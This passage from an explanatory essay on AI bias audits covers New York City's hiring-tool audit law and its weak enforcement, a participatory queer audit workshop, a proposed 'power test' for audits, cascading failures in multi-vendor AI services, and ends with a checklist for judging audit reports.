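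Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom were at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, where 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.8, because the 53% counts audits with any low ratio and the 96% counts individual ratios. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per report. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports would contain at least one low ratio.

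The quality of the audits is a bigger concern than the number of low ratios. An auditor may use test data when there aren't enough real records, and one report used scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit will tend to find equal treatment whatever the tool does. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to share results from the same analyses, which made it hard to tell what any one employer's applicants had experienced. In 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job.

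Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of audits. To see how much this could matter, suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selects *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate must lie between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selects 90 of the 200 applicants known to be in group B, and 50% of the most selected group. The impact ratio is then 0.90. If another 100 applicants have no recorded group, group B's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. If the other group's rate stays the same, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants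 had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know which group most applicants belonged to. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Enforcement and changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Since all 32 had published something, this comparison can't show how many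 employers ignored the law altogether.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two in the period. The comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

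Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. They report that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. The department promised better handling of complaints and more technical help, but declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to have such evidence because it had received only two complaints and the helpline had misdirected most test calls.

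The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A council bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office in the department to receive complaints and recommend action.

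Adding investigators will have limited effect while employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city could require an employer that uses hiring software but considers it exempt to file a short signed explanation, which investigators could check. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive, because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

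New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines the groups as the categories that employers must report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In December 2026, the commission voted to end that reporting. Unless the city writes its own list, employers may argue that the law no longer specifies any groups.

### An audit by the people affected

New York's audits begin with a fixed set of groups and a ratio. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, began with people's experience. At EurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, 16 queer participants spent 90 minutes examining four kinds of AI system. Four people worked on each:

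- a mental health chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that targets advertisements using what people tell it
- a system that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful posts to train moderation systems

Each group had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet, sorting harms into four types that researchers first developed to classify harms to children online: content (what a system shows or removes), conduct (the behaviour it enables), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms people must accept). The groups also traced each harm to a stage of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system, and then compared findings.

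In all four cases, the groups traced harms to how the problem was defined and how the data was collected. The group examining image moderation asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose idea of an acceptable body the definition reflected. The groups also objected to terms under which people give up intimate information, or do distressing work, with little power to complain. But the chatbot group acknowledged that a flawed chatbot might be better than nothing for someone in a hostile home with no safe way to see a therapist.

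A statistical audit could easily miss some of these harms. The moderation group pointed out that people who expect a system to remove their pictures stop posting them. Suppose a platform removes 50 of 1,000 pictures posted by drag performers. The next year, the performers hold back the kinds of picture they expect to lose, and the platform removes 8 of the 800 they post. The removal rate has fallen from 5% to 1%, which looks like an improvement even though the performers posted 200 fewer pictures.

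The workshop can't show how common these harms are or that a particular product causes them. Participants considered types of system rather than actual products. They were conference attendees with technical backgrounds, and Pranav and colleagues didn't ask about other aspects of their identity. The shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar conclusions. Nobody conducted a conventional audit of the same systems, so the study doesn't prove that the method finds harms other audits miss.

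It is better evidence that such a workshop can quickly produce specific suspicions for others to test. An auditor could submit matched photographs of drag performers and other performers to a real moderation system, then survey both groups about what they no longer post.

### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that audits should ask who defined the problem, because an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unjust policy. They call this "bias laundering", and it can happen without any intent to deceive. An organisation turns a political choice into a technical target, an auditor confirms that the system meets the target, and the choice then looks like a neutral finding.

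Their main example is the care-management software, which would have passed an audit of how accurately it predicted costs. They overstate how much a better label could help by quoting the share of Black patients from the simulation instead of the smaller improvement from retraining, but the example still supports their argument.

Auditors have good reason to be wary of the proposal. They need criteria they can verify, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether an objective is legitimate. A company could then hire the one who agreed with it. But much of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask for is factual:

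| Question in the power test | What an auditor can verify | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Dated records of who chose the target, the alternatives they considered and the proxies they used | Whether the target is legitimate |
| Who controls the system? | Ownership, access to logs, and whether the customer can change supplier without losing data | How much dependence on a supplier is acceptable |
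| Who benefits and who bears the errors? | Savings, errors, and the time people spend correcting mistakes, by group | Whether the savings justify the burden |
| Who can contest a decision? | How many test appeals reach someone who can change the outcome, and how quickly | What remedy people deserve |

The comptroller's calls to the helpline were a test of the last kind. They gave a clear number without requiring anyone to define justice.

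An auditor should therefore report the facts in the middle column and leave the judgements to people with the authority to make them, such as elected officials or courts. In Amsterdam, such a report would have set out the error rates alongside the Participation Council's objection to screening every applicant, and the city would have had to answer that objection publicly. The weakness is that companies may write their reasons after making the decision. Checking document dates and interviewing the staff involved would make that harder.

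Ragnedda and Ruiu want to add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews instead of creating a new regulator. That would keep the cost down, but it would also lengthen assessments that few people read.

### When no one sees the whole system

Many AI services now combine parts from several companies, and each company can usually see only its own. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a language model from a third source writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file because of one remark about stress.

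Each part of the chatbot may have worked as its maker intended. An audit of the language model alone would miss the problem, while an audit of the finished chatbot might find it without showing which part to change. Neumann and Singh recommend also auditing the interactions between parts. Using an open model helps only to a limited extent, because the filters, instructions and databases around it can remain secret.

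Their paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often such failures occur. An example shows why they could matter for groups. Suppose a service has three parts that work in sequence, and each handles 98% of group A's cases correctly and 93% of group B's. Each supplier can report a gap of 5 points. If the errors are independent and no part corrects another's, the whole service handles 94% of group A's cases correctly and 80% of group B's, a gap of 14 points.

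The organisation that deploys the service is best placed to commission this kind of audit, because it has contracts with at least some of the suppliers and can require them to record inputs, outputs and version numbers. An auditor can then send the same test cases through the whole service, find the part where the groups' results diverge, and replace that part to see whether the gap closes. The auditor should repeat the test when any supplier changes its product. This kind of testing is harder with AI agents that choose their own tools during a task, because two identical requests may go through different parts.

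### A checklist for reading an audit report

A reader can apply these checks without technical training. A report that leaves several of them unaddressed is weak evidence about how the system affects any group, even if its conclusion is favourable.

| Check | What a good report states | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The version, setting and decision tested, and the harms and groups left out | It calls the system "fair" or "free of bias" without naming a measure |
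| Population | Where the cases came from and how they resemble the people now affected | It pools employers or jobs, or uses invented cases without explaining why |
| Date of data | When the records were made, and any later change to rules or software | A new report reuses an old dataset |
| Group sizes | The number of people in each group, the range of uncertainty and the number whose group is unknown | More people are missing from the results than included |
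| Pass marks | The minimum result for each group, who set it and when | Someone chose the mark after seeing the results |
| Access | Whether the auditor saw outputs, real decisions, or the model and its data | The maker selected the cases |
| Funding | Who paid, who could edit or block the report, and what else the auditor sells to the client | The auditor has never published a failure |
| Unresolved failures | Every group that failed or that nobody tested, with a named person and a deadline for each repair | The summary omits problems that appear in the full report |
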